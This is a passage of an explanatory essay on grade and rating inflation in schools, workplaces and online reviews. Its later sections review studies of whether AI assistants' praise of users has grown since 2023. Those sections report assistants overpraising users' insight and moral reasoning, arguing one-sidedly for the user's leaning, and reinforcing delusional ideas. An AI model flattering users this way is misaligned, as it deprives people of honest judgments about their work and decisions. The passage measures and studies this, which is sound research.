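This contagion disappears if the quality of the two schools' classes is unrelated. A second school to compare with also gives employers more information, so in the model two related schools each exaggerate less than a school that employers judge alone. Yang and Yip (2003) give a simpler explanation in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*. A university that gives a weak student an A lowers the average quality of A students everywhere but bears only part of the harm, much as a fishing boat bears only part of the harm from overfishing.

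### Hiding differences to place the whole class

Chan and colleagues explain why marks may be too high. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, also explain why a school might prefer marks that do not distinguish its students, even if nobody is misled about the class as a whole. In their model, employers know how each school grades and how good its students are on average. A school chooses only how much to reveal about individual students.

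Students' abilities and the desirability of jobs both run from 0 to 100, and students who appear more able to employers get better jobs. At half of the schools, abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At the other half, they are spread evenly from 0 to 50. If every school fully reveals its students' abilities, a student of ability 50 outranks three-quarters of all students and gets a job with a desirability of 75. Each extra point of ability therefore improves a student's job by 1.5 points below ability 50, but by only half a point above it.

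Suppose two students at one of the full-range schools have abilities of 25 and 75. With honest transcripts, they get jobs worth 37.5 and 87.5, an average of 62.5. If the school gives them identical transcripts, employers treat both as having an ability of 50, and both get jobs worth 75. The weaker student gains much more than the stronger one loses. A full-range school that hides all its grades also raises the average placement of the whole class from 62.5 to 75.

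That gain shrinks when other schools copy the idea, because the number of good jobs is fixed. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's equilibrium, the full-range schools blur their transcripts just enough that no student looks better than a 75. Their average placement is 66.7, while the weaker schools' average falls from 37.5 to 33.3. The very best students lose, because employers can no longer pick them out.

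Schools do hide information about their students. Ostrovsky and Schwarz point to Stanford's business school, which grades students on a curve but lets them decide whether to show employers their grades. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguishes a B+ from a B− on its internal transcripts but not on its official ones. Nearly 40% of high schools do not tell colleges how their students rank. Grades also become less informative when they bunch together, as they did at Harvard between the mid-1980s and 2001, when the share of As and A-minuses climbed toward half.

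In the model, whether a school gains by blurring its transcripts depends on the job market. If the market had many strong students and few weak ones, extra ability would bring the largest rewards at the top, so a school would gain nothing by making its students harder to tell apart. The model also explains compressed marks better than high ones. A school could blur its transcripts by giving everyone a C, as Chan and colleagues point out, and employers who understood the system would learn as much as if everyone got an A. Ostrovsky and Schwarz themselves suggest that grade inflation may have unintentionally made transcripts less informative.

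Less informative grades do not necessarily leave employers worse off. A VoxEU article on work by Raphael Boleslavsky and Christopher Cotton argues that schools free to grade strategically also have more reason to improve their teaching. Employers might then get better graduates despite vaguer transcripts. This is a theoretical possibility, and it would not make the grades more accurate.

### Why managers rate nearly everyone well

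Workplace appraisals show the same bunching. Golman and Bhatia cite research in which firms placed 60% to 70% of employees in the top two categories of a five-point scale. In the 1980s, managers at the drug company Merck used a thirteen-point scale but put the vast majority of employees in the top five categories, and over 70% of those in just three.

Managers may rate generously to help the people they work with, keep them motivated or avoid an argument. They may also keep ratings close together deliberately, because large differences in reward can make colleagues less willing to help one another. Ratings are more lenient when they determine pay, which suggests that managers are thinking about the consequences.

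In Golman and Bhatia's model, the manager's leniency depends on uncertainty, because a manager who could observe competence perfectly would report it accurately. If the noise in the signals doubled in their worked example and the manager were no kinder than before, the two employees' ratings would change from 61.5 and 48.7 to about 60.2 and 54.0. The gap would shrink from 12.8 points to about 6, and the average rating would rise by two points.

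The model therefore implies that clearer evidence about performance should make ratings lower and more widely spread. An experiment in *How Control System Design Affects Performance Evaluation Compression* (2016) supports this only in part. More accurate information led managers to differentiate more between stronger and weaker employees, but only when evaluation outcomes were transparent. Managers may not act on better information if they have little reason to.

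*Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) studies supervisors who reward the subordinates they like. By itself, this could spread ratings out rather than compress them, since favourites would get higher ratings than equally good colleagues. But it compresses pay, because a firm that cannot trust its supervisors' ratings makes pay depend less on them and relies more on bureaucratic rules or fixed wages for each job. Checking supervisors directly is difficult, partly because it encourages "yes men" who report what their superiors want to hear.

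Prendergast and Topel (1996) argue that supervisors value authority over their subordinates, so a firm has to weigh the harm from favouritism against their desire for it. On this account, inaccurate ratings can persist for years because removing the discretion that produces them would hurt the firm in another way, by taking away authority that supervisors value.

### Why these models predict a high level more readily than a rise

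All of these models can produce marks that are too high or too close together, but none produces marks that keep rising while everything else stays the same. In Chan and colleagues' model, the more often a school marks easily, the less employers value its As, until easy marking no longer benefits the school. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's model, the amount of information schools reveal changes only if the distribution of abilities or jobs changes.

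The manager in Golman and Bhatia's model adds the same number of points to each year's ratings. If she came to think that underrating is twelve times as bad as overrating, instead of six times, her ratings would rise by only about 1.7 points on a scale where average competence is 50. For her ratings to climb steadily, her aversion to underrating would have to grow faster and faster.

Habit may also keep ratings from changing. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied a disruption that left managers without employees' self-evaluations. Gender and race gaps in ratings did not change, because managers relied on ratings from previous years. Doing so would preserve an old bias without increasing it.

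These theories can explain a rise in grades only if some outside condition changes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model does little to explain why grades keep rising, and suggest that colleges have come to care more about pleasing students and parents who expect a return on high fees. Course evaluations and pressure to raise completion rates could have had a similar effect. The timing at Harvard fits only roughly. Evaluations became compulsory in 2008, but according to Claybaugh, grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, then jumped again during the year of remote teaching.

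Contagion can spread the effect of a single change over many years. If one college becomes more generous and others respond a year or two later, the first has a reason to go further, and grades climb in steps. In the model these steps lead to a new stable level, though they look like a continuing trend while they last. Because grades cannot rise past an A, it is hard to tell from the record so far whether the rise is a long adjustment or a trend with no natural end. The fall in As at Harvard shows that a college can also bring grades down when its faculty act together.

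### What the theories would require of AI companies

This explanation applies to AI only if whoever controls the marks gains when the recipient is pleased. A company that sells an assistant plausibly does, if users who enjoy its praise come back more often. Paid annotators mostly do not, because they are rating an AI's answer rather than the work of someone who might be grateful. A closer parallel would be a developer that publishes its own annotators' ratings of its models, since high scores would help it attract customers.

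The theories also assume that whoever reads the mark cannot check it against the work. This is often true of someone who asks an assistant whether a business plan is good, since they ask because they cannot judge for themselves. But the theories also involve a third party who acts on the mark, such as an employer who pays a graduate more because of an A. An assistant's praise rarely reaches anyone but the user, so the signalling model fits best in the less common case where the user shows it to an investor, a teacher or an editor.

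Researchers could test the predictions that follow from these conditions. Assistants should overpraise poems and business ideas more than computer code, which users can check by running it. Excess praise should grow over time only if companies start to gain more from pleasing users, or if users become less able to check the praise. If contagion works as it does between schools, one company's move toward flattery should make its competitors' praise more generous too, while a company whose users could easily compare its verdicts with a stricter assistant's should have less to gain from flattery.

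## The case that rising ratings reflect better quality or a different set of raters

An average rating can rise, or stay near the top of its scale for years, even if no rater becomes more generous. Sellers may have improved, different people may be posting ratings, or buyers may have become better at picking things they like. Bondi and Rossi, in *Online Reviews*, split a rating into several components, including the quality of the experience, the buyer's expectations and tastes, strategic distortion, and the decision to post at all. A change in any of them can move the average, so a rising average is weak evidence of falling standards until the other explanations are ruled out.

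### Better sellers

eBay offers a clear case of ratings that improved because service did. Before eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, in May 2008, sellers retaliated against more than a third of the negative ratings they received. Once buyers could complain without fear, one might have expected more complaints. Instead, negative ratings fell by 50%, according to Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the empirical research. Buyers also opened fewer disputes. That second measure makes a real improvement much more believable, because a buyer who merely rates more kindly still has every reason to pursue a refund.

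Researchers disagree about how service improved. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better service. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied but that sellers did not leave at a higher rate. The two findings are partly compatible, since a weak seller can lose business without leaving the market.

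A site's average rating can rise considerably when sales shift from weaker sellers to better ones. Suppose half of a site's sales come from sellers who average 4.8 stars and half from sellers who average 4.0, for a site average of 4.4. If the weaker group's share of sales drops to a tenth, the site's average rises to 4.72, even though no seller has improved and no buyer has changed standards. But a single reform raises the average only once. For the average to keep rising for years, sellers would have to keep improving, or weak ones would have to keep losing their share of sales.

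### Silence in the middle of the scale

Most sites let buyers decide whether to post a rating, so many ratings are missing. In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) tried to find out what the missing ratings would be. They began with Amazon reviews of about 80,000 books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. Ratings averaged about 4 stars in all three categories. Most products had a J-shaped distribution, with some one-star ratings, few in the middle and many five-star ratings. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for 90%.

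They then gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD and asked all of them to rate it. Sixty did, and their ratings looked very different from those on Amazon:

| Ratings of the same CD | Students asked to rate it | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| 1 star | 7% | 17% |
| 2 to 4 stars | about 90% | under 40% |
| 5 stars | 3% | almost half |

Hu and colleagues infer two biases. Purchasing bias raises the average rating because people buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product mostly never rate it. Under-reporting bias leaves fewer ratings in the middle of the scale because buyers with moderate opinions rarely post, and it can raise or lower the average. The experiment cannot separate the two biases because the students neither bought the CD nor chose to post. It also covers only one CD and one group of students.

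Their model shows how honest ratings can still add up to a misleading average. A person's satisfaction is

*u* = *q* + *v*

where *q* is the product's quality and *v* is personal taste, which follows a normal distribution around zero. People buy only if *u* is at least as high as the price, and post only if *u* falls below a lower cutoff or above a higher one. Suppose that quality is 0, tastes have a standard deviation of 1, the price is −1 and the cutoffs are −0.5 and 1 (values chosen here for illustration). Average satisfaction is then 0 across the whole population, 0.29 among buyers and 0.43 among those who post.

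Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) later tested how general the J-shape is by measuring polarity in over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Polarity is the share of ratings in the top and bottom fifths of the scale, which are ones and fives on a five-star scale. If raters used all five marks equally often, polarity would be 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms had polar distributions, including Amazon and Airbnb, but Netflix, the film site MovieLens and the beer site RateBeer were below 30%. Ratings were less polar where the typical user reviewed many products, and the number of reviews per user accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms.

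The same pattern appeared within Yelp. When frequent and infrequent reviewers rated the same restaurants, ones and fives made up 36% of the frequent reviewers' ratings and 57% of the infrequent reviewers'. In two experiments, the researchers asked about 300 students to review either the last restaurant or book they had experienced or the one they would be most likely to review. Ratings clustered at the extremes only with the second request. In a 2018 working paper, *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller and colleagues called this selectivity "the main driver" of the pattern, but the published abstract calls it "an important driver".

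Selective posting explains the scarcity of middling ratings better than it explains the high average. Students who had to review their last restaurant or book most often gave it four stars, so ratings were high even when nobody could choose what to review. At 63% of the Yelp restaurants, frequent reviewers' ratings leaned more positive than infrequent reviewers' ratings. These high ratings could come from leniency, or from people choosing restaurants and books they expect to like.

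Customers' silence also cannot make an average rating rise over time unless the pattern of who stays silent changes. Suppose that, if all 100 customers were asked, ten would give 1 star, ten 2, twenty 3, forty 4 and twenty 5, for an average of 3.5. If half of the 1-star and 5-star groups post their ratings and a tenth of the others do, the posted average is 3.59. If unhappy customers then start complaining to customer service instead, and only a fifth of the 1-star group posts, the posted average rises to 4.0 even though no customer's opinion has changed.

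Sites can cause such shifts themselves by changing how they ask for reviews. Sterner describes a field experiment in which Airbnb offered guests coupons to review properties that had no reviews. The resulting reviews were more negative than unprompted ones. At online retailers, by contrast, emailed invitations brought in more positive reviews. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, a study of two film sites, combining the ratings of experienced and novice users can also bias averages, because experience can affect both what people choose and how they rate it.

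### Why book ratings fall

If buyers choose what they expect to like, the keenest should buy first. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, use this idea to explain why a book's average rating usually falls after publication. In simplified form, their model predicts that

early average = *q* + *ρ* × *σ* × *d*

Here *q* is the average rating that all readers would give, *σ* is the spread of their opinions, and *d* is how much keener early buyers are than the typical reader, in standard deviations. *ρ* is the correlation between attraction to a book before purchase and enjoyment afterwards. If *ρ* is 0.5, *σ* is 0.8 stars and *d* is 1, the first reviews will be 0.4 stars too high. If *ρ* is negative, perhaps because early buyers of some software are especially sensitive to defects, ratings should start low and rise.

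Li and Hitt tested the idea on Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardbacks published between 2000 and 2004. Apart from a negligible term, the curve that best fits a book's average rating *t* weeks after release is

average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156*t*)

The curve of book ratings starts at 4.31 and drops to about 4.1 after four weeks and 3.91 after twenty. Leaving out the first five reviews, which friends of the author or the publisher might have written, barely changed the curve. Ratings were also more likely to fall when the author had already published more books, as one would expect if established fans bought first.

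Not every book followed this curve. Ratings fell for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no significant trend for the rest. These shares probably overstate how many books had a real trend, because each point on a book's curve averages all its reviews so far. Neighbouring points therefore share most of their data, and chance movements can look like trends.

Among the 1,560 books with falling ratings, 427 dipped below their long-run average before recovering. The dip lasted from about week 6 to week 19 and averaged 0.16 stars. Li and Hitt argue that fans' praise persuades less suitable readers to buy, and that these readers' disappointed ratings then lower the average. If buyers had allowed for the fans' enthusiasm, the average would have fallen to its long-run level without dipping below it.

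Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separate the effect of a book's age from that of the order of its reviews. Holding time, reviewer and book constant, they found that each rating was on average lower than the one before. One explanation they support is that when previous reviewers differ greatly, buyers find it harder to tell which reviews apply to them, so more reviews can lead to more mistaken purchases.

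Once Godes and Silva accounted for the calendar date, ratings rose with the time a book had been on sale. Without that adjustment, ratings appear to fall as a book ages, so part of the apparent effect of age may have been a decline across the whole site. Li and Hitt's curve does not adjust for the date. The fall it shows is still well supported, but it is less certain that departing fans caused all of it.

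### Falling for each book, rising for the site

Ratings can fall for every product on a site while the site's average rises. In the invented example below, readers review only this year's and last year's books, in equal numbers:

| Average rating of | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's books | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Last year's books | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| All books reviewed | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

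Books released in 2001 fall from an average rating of 4.0 to 3.6 in their second year, and books released in 2002 fall from 4.2 to 3.8. The site's average still rises by 0.2 a year because each year's new books start higher. They could start higher because the books are better or because raters are more lenient, and the later decline in each book's ratings doesn't show which.

The site's average can also rise if new books attract a larger share of the reviews. If new books always average 4.2 and older ones 3.8, raising the new books' share from 30% to 70% lifts the average from 3.92 to 4.08.

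The falling ratings of books also show how re-rating old items to detect a change in standards can mislead. The comparison works only if the new raters are comparable to the original ones. A novel's hundredth reviewer may give it fewer stars than its first because the first was a fan, even if readers' standards have not changed.

### Where each explanation fits

Selective posting could distort average ratings much less in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, because employers left feedback on 81.8% of the jobs they could rate. As an extreme case, suppose that every employer posted in 2007, that only 81.8% did in 2016, and that all the silent ones would have given one star. The true average in 2016 would then have been 4.15 instead of 4.85, still well above the 3.74 of early 2007.

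Better work or better matches between employers and workers could have made employers more satisfied, but their private scores fell, which counts against that. Filippas and colleagues also ran tests that they say rule out changes in the mix of employers, workers and tasks. These explanations can therefore account for only part of the rise in this marketplace.

For books, CDs and other impersonal goods, selection (who chooses to leave a rating) is the better-supported explanation. Most buyers don't post ratings, reviewers don't have to face the author, and ratings of individual books often fall over time.

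The division between people and products has exceptions, however. Negative ratings on eBay fell because service improved, even though sellers there are identifiable and could once retaliate. Janssen and Ribar found that ratings of wine, an impersonal product, rose while the written comments did not support the rise. The comments' emotional tone, which they measured separately, stayed roughly flat. If drinkers had become better at choosing wines they liked, their comments should have grown warmer. Knowing what is being rated therefore helps predict which explanation will matter most, but quality still has to be measured separately.

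The sceptic's case is much weaker for paid annotation, because annotators mark the answers a developer assigns them and have little chance to skip the middling ones. Their marks could still rise without any change in standards, because AI models have improved and the developer may have hired different annotators or given them different prompts. Users with no strong opinion can skip thumbs feedback, as they can an Amazon review, so a growing share of thumbs-up may only mean that different users are responding. Users also choose what to show an assistant, so its warmer praise may be deserved if they now bring more polished drafts.

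To show inflation in either praise or ratings, researchers need a measure of quality that stays fixed when grading standards change. For code, they could use the results of a fixed set of tests. A reward model retrained on each year's ratings would be a poor choice because it would learn the annotators' new standard, and its scores would rise with theirs whether or not the answers had improved.

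## Has praise from AI assistants grown since 2023?

Assistants often praise users more than their contributions warrant, but there is little evidence that they do so more each year. The best evidence on the trend comes from researchers who sent identical messages to older and newer models, which holds the quality of the user's contribution constant.

### How much praise is excessive

Vennemeyer and colleagues call their measure of excess praise SyPr. An AI model reads a response sentence by sentence and picks out any praise for the user as a person, for the user's effort or reasoning, or for the answer itself. It then rates the strength of each piece of praise, and the researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A plain "That's correct" counts as very weak praise. The sum of the converted ratings is the observed praise, *P*.

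Warranted praise depends on the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the score one would expect from that user, *E*, both between 0 and 1. On a maths problem, *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a moral question, it is the score that the user's reasoning earns under a marking scheme. The gap between them, Δ = *V* − *E*, shows how far the user has beaten expectations. Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 responses as appropriate or excessive, and the team used some of these labels to fit a formula for warranted praise:

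*W* = 3.22 × σ(4.23Δ − 1.34)

Warranted praise rises with Δ but never exceeds 3.22, because σ always lies between 0 and 1. Excess praise is the amount by which *P* exceeds *W*.

Suppose an assistant replies to a simple sum with two sentences that praise the answer, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, so that *P* is 1.2. (These strengths are invented, but the expected scores below are GPT-5.4's estimates for each kind of user.)

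| User and answer | *V* | *E* | Δ | Warranted praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, right | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.01 | 0 |
| Five-year-old, wrong | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Engineer, right | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Engineer, wrong | 0 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.01 | 1.19 |

The full method repeats this calculation for each of the three kinds of praise, multiplies each excess by a fitted weight and adds the results.

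Judging users against expectations means that a professor's excellent essay warrants no more praise than a beginner's passable one if each is as good as expected. Someone who asks whether a business plan is good may want a verdict on the plan alone. But expectations seem to matter to people who judge praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how often their score, SyPr, ranked a randomly chosen excessive response above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would succeed half the time. SyPr succeeded 91.9% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a version that ignored the user's expected ability and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 when simply asked to rate the response for excessive praise.

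The researchers produced the labels behind these figures themselves. Because they might share unusual views about praise, they also asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, to label responses using only a definition of praise. SyPr's success rate fell to 84.3% against the teachers' labels, still well above GPT-5.4's 69.9%. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other (0.581 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.454 on average). People can recognise excessive praise but disagree about how much is excessive, so any percentage depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

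With that line, the rates for four assistants were:

| Assistant | Responses with any praise | Responses with excess praise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |

The order of the top two, Claude and GPT-5.4, is doubtful. The researchers hand-labelled responses and found excessive praise in 18.6% of Claude's and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap between these two and the other two assistants, Qwen and DeepSeek, is much larger, but the researchers did not hand-label responses from Qwen or DeepSeek.

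These rates also depend heavily on what the test contained. Of its 13,200 cases, 7,200 involved either moral reasoning or statements that sound profound but mean little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The rest were questions in maths, chemistry and economics, where excess praise was rare. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of those about chemistry. The rate for moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. People would therefore encounter much less flattery than the overall rates suggest if they mostly ask for help with chemistry homework, and more if they mostly discuss ethical dilemmas.

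The contrast also appears in human labels, though it is less extreme for Claude, at 29.6% for moral reasoning and 5.7% for chemistry. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 49.6% and 1.0%. This is consistent with theories of strategic marking, which imply that assistants overpraise most where users cannot check the verdict, but there are simpler explanations. A chemistry answer is either right or wrong, so an assistant can do little beyond confirming or correcting it. SyPr also adds up praise across sentences, so a long discussion of someone's moral reasoning has more room for excess than a short confirmation.

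Assistants most often overpraised users' insight, describing ordinary contributions as unusually nuanced or sophisticated. Depending on the assistant, 17.2% to 43.0% of responses did this, compared with 4.2% to 5.0% that overpraised a completed task.

### Praise that barely responds to quality

The assistants in these tests were lenient, and they also varied their praise much less than the cases warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the cases into ten groups according to how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, the average praise warranted in GPT-5.4's cases rose from 0.04 to 8.12 (across all three kinds of praise), while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The other three assistants showed a similar pattern.

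The nearly 200-fold increase in warranted praise should not be taken literally. The researchers' labels distinguish appropriate praise from excessive praise, so they show when an assistant praised too much but provide little information about how much more it could have praised. Once warranted praise is higher than any praise assistants actually give, the data cannot be used to tell whether it should be 3 or 8. However, the narrow range of observed praise does not depend on the formula, and it makes an assistant's compliments a poor guide to the quality of one's work.

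Assistants also varied their praise little with the user's expected ability. In maths, chemistry and economics, GPT-5.4 praised between 55.4% and 60.0% of users at every ability level. Claude adjusted more, praising 67.7% of the users expected to be least able and about 51% of those expected to be most able. On moral questions and supposedly profound statements, assistants praised even experts at high rates.

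AI assistants gave excess praise more often when asked for an opinion. Vennemeyer and colleagues ran every case twice, once with the user's message alone and once with "What do you think?" added at the end. The question raised the rate of excess praise from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude. The reported increase for GPT-5.4 is from 7.1% to 15.2%, but those two rates average about 11% and its overall rate is given as 15.1%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong. The other assistants' figures don't have this mismatch.

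Adding one question that asks for an assistant's opinion increases excess praise. If people now ask for opinions more often than they did in 2023, they will receive more excess praise even from a model that has not changed.

### Old and new models given the same messages

SyPr does not yet have a series over time because the four assistants are all recent. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make the broadest comparison across time in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. To check whether the two OpenAI models in their experiment on AI advice were typical, they sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In each message, the user described a decision, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. There were 30 decisions, each with two messages in which the user leaned in opposite directions.

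Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged every first reply. It counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning and rated how much the reply agreed with the user and how flattering or critical it was. All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and all flattered users on average.

The newer models were not clearly worse, although the first few models released gave moderately less one-sided arguments than later ones. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has risen slightly, but a rise that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.136). Even if the rise is real, Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as a version they instructed to support the user's leaning. They found no significant trend in flattery either.

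The flattery result bears most directly on praise. The 0.136 figure concerns arguments, and an assistant can present a one-sided case without giving compliments, or call a plan brilliant and then list its flaws.

The difference between the earliest models and the rest could mean that sycophancy rose before 2024 and then levelled off. That would be an increase since 2023, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a handful of models. The scoring may also have exaggerated the increase. In 24.4% of cases across all models, the judge found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted these replies as evenly balanced. If early models gave no arguments more often than later ones, they would have looked more balanced than they were.

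The test could also have missed a rise in praise. The instructions asked for friendly replies of about two sentences, which left little room for compliments. The users were also choosing between options and had not written anything for the assistant to praise, so an assistant that now praises poems much more might show no change when asked about sharing $3.

The comparison also gives each model equal weight, although some have far more users than others. If a popular assistant became more flattering while several obscure ones became less so, the average user could receive more praise even if the average across models didn't change.

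### Compliments in three families of models

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed picture in *Feedback Forensics*, which presents tools for measuring the manner of AI answers. The researchers have since added newer models. They gave 500 user-written prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They paired each answer with the one that a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the same prompt. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, including complimenting the user's question or prompt.

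They summarise the result with a measure they call strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. The value of κ shows how consistently it picked the model being tested, from −1 for never to 1 for always, with 0 for half of the time. In this setting the formula simplifies to

strength = (pairs where the model complimented more − pairs where GPT-4o did) / all pairs

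Suppose the tested model complimented the user more in 285 of the 500 pairs and GPT-4o did so in 10, while the judge chose neither answer in the other 205. Relevance is then 0.59, κ is about 0.93, and strength is 0.55.

That is the value that Findeis and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that their Gemini judge was not distorting the results, they repeated the exercise with Claude Haiku 4.5:

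| Model, from oldest to newest in each family | Strength, Gemini as judge | Strength, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.55 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.03 | +0.05 |
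| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.03 | +0.14 |

Praise did not rise steadily in any model family. Claude models stayed close to GPT-4o's level throughout. OpenAI's models became more complimentary with GPT-5-Chat, dropped below GPT-4o with GPT-5.1-Chat, and then returned to about GPT-4o's level. Google's models became much less complimentary after Gemini 2.5 Pro. These large changes are far outside the margins of error; the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is 0.50 to 0.59.

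Findeis and colleagues describe the pattern as convergence, because the three families end up at similar levels. It can also be read as a series of rises followed by corrections. OpenAI's models fit that reading best, since their praise rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5-Chat and then fell. Google's models show only a fall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the earliest Gemini model tested, so the results don't show whether its predecessors were less complimentary.

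Some indirect evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users unusually often for its time. Findeis and colleagues applied the same judge to pairs of answers collected on Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024, and only 17% of the pairs were judged to differ in compliments. For pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the figure must have been at least 55%. These figures don't measure how common compliments were overall, because two equally flattering answers would count as no difference. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users far more often than GPT-4o did.

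The falls may have had different causes. GPT-5.1-Chat's answers were much shorter than GPT-4o's, so it may have given fewer compliments partly because it wrote less. Length cannot explain the fall in Google's models, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer answers than GPT-4o but did not compliment users more. Gemini 3 Pro was also much less polite, friendly and enthusiastic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests a broad change of tone.

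Complimenting a question is only one kind of praise, and probably the easiest to remove. A developer could train an assistant to stop opening with "Great question!" without making it any more honest about a weak essay, so fewer compliments on questions do not guarantee less praise overall. In SyPr's results, GPT-5.4 praised moral reasoning excessively about half of the time, even though the chat models OpenAI had released shortly before it complimented questions no more than GPT-4o did. The two studies tested different models in different ways, so they do not prove that flattery moved from questions to arguments.

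### How the measures could mislead

AI models did most of the judging in these studies, and their standards may change as developers update them. A difference between the results of a study with a 2023 judge and one with a 2026 judge could therefore come from the judges. Each comparison above avoids this problem because a single judge assessed both old and new models. But a judge that rates flattery imprecisely can still make a real trend harder to detect. This could have happened in the comparison of 54 models, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was a mediocre judge of excessive praise. Conlon and Schwardmann reported that their judge's ratings correlated highly with those of human research assistants, but they checked only conversations from their experiment, all of them with the same two OpenAI models.

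Scores can depend heavily on which AI model is the judge. In Feedback Forensics, switching the judge from Gemini to Claude changed GPT-5.1-Chat's score for casual language from 0.03 to 0.63. The judges agreed much more closely on compliments, where no model's score changed by more than 0.11. That difference is small compared with the fall in Google's scores, but large enough to cast doubt on the slight rise from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Feedback Forensics also compared its AI judges with human ones on ten traits, but not on compliments.

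A relative measure has a different weakness. Comparing each year's models only with one another would miss a shift that affected all of them equally. Feedback Forensics avoids this for recent models by comparing them with a fixed version of GPT-4o, so all the scores would have risen if every company's assistants had become more flattering since November 2024. But the series cannot detect any rise before then. A score of zero means that a model is as complimentary as GPT-4o, which may itself have been more complimentary than the assistants of 2023.

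A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. An AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, which was defined mainly as overt praise. When the researchers tested the same version of a model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

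Most models in Feedback Forensics have names without dates, so their developers may have changed them before or after the test. Each score therefore describes a model only as it was when tested. Later comparisons may also miss versions that a company quickly withdrew, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Results can depend on how researchers reach the model, even on the same day. Most tests use an API, which lets software send messages to a model directly, while ordinary users type into an app or website. Kirgis and colleagues used API versions that, according to OpenAI's documentation, exist so that researchers can evaluate the models behind ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on ChatGPT's website, counting sycophancy together with escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite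 direction. There were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a trend measured through APIs may not match the one users experienced.

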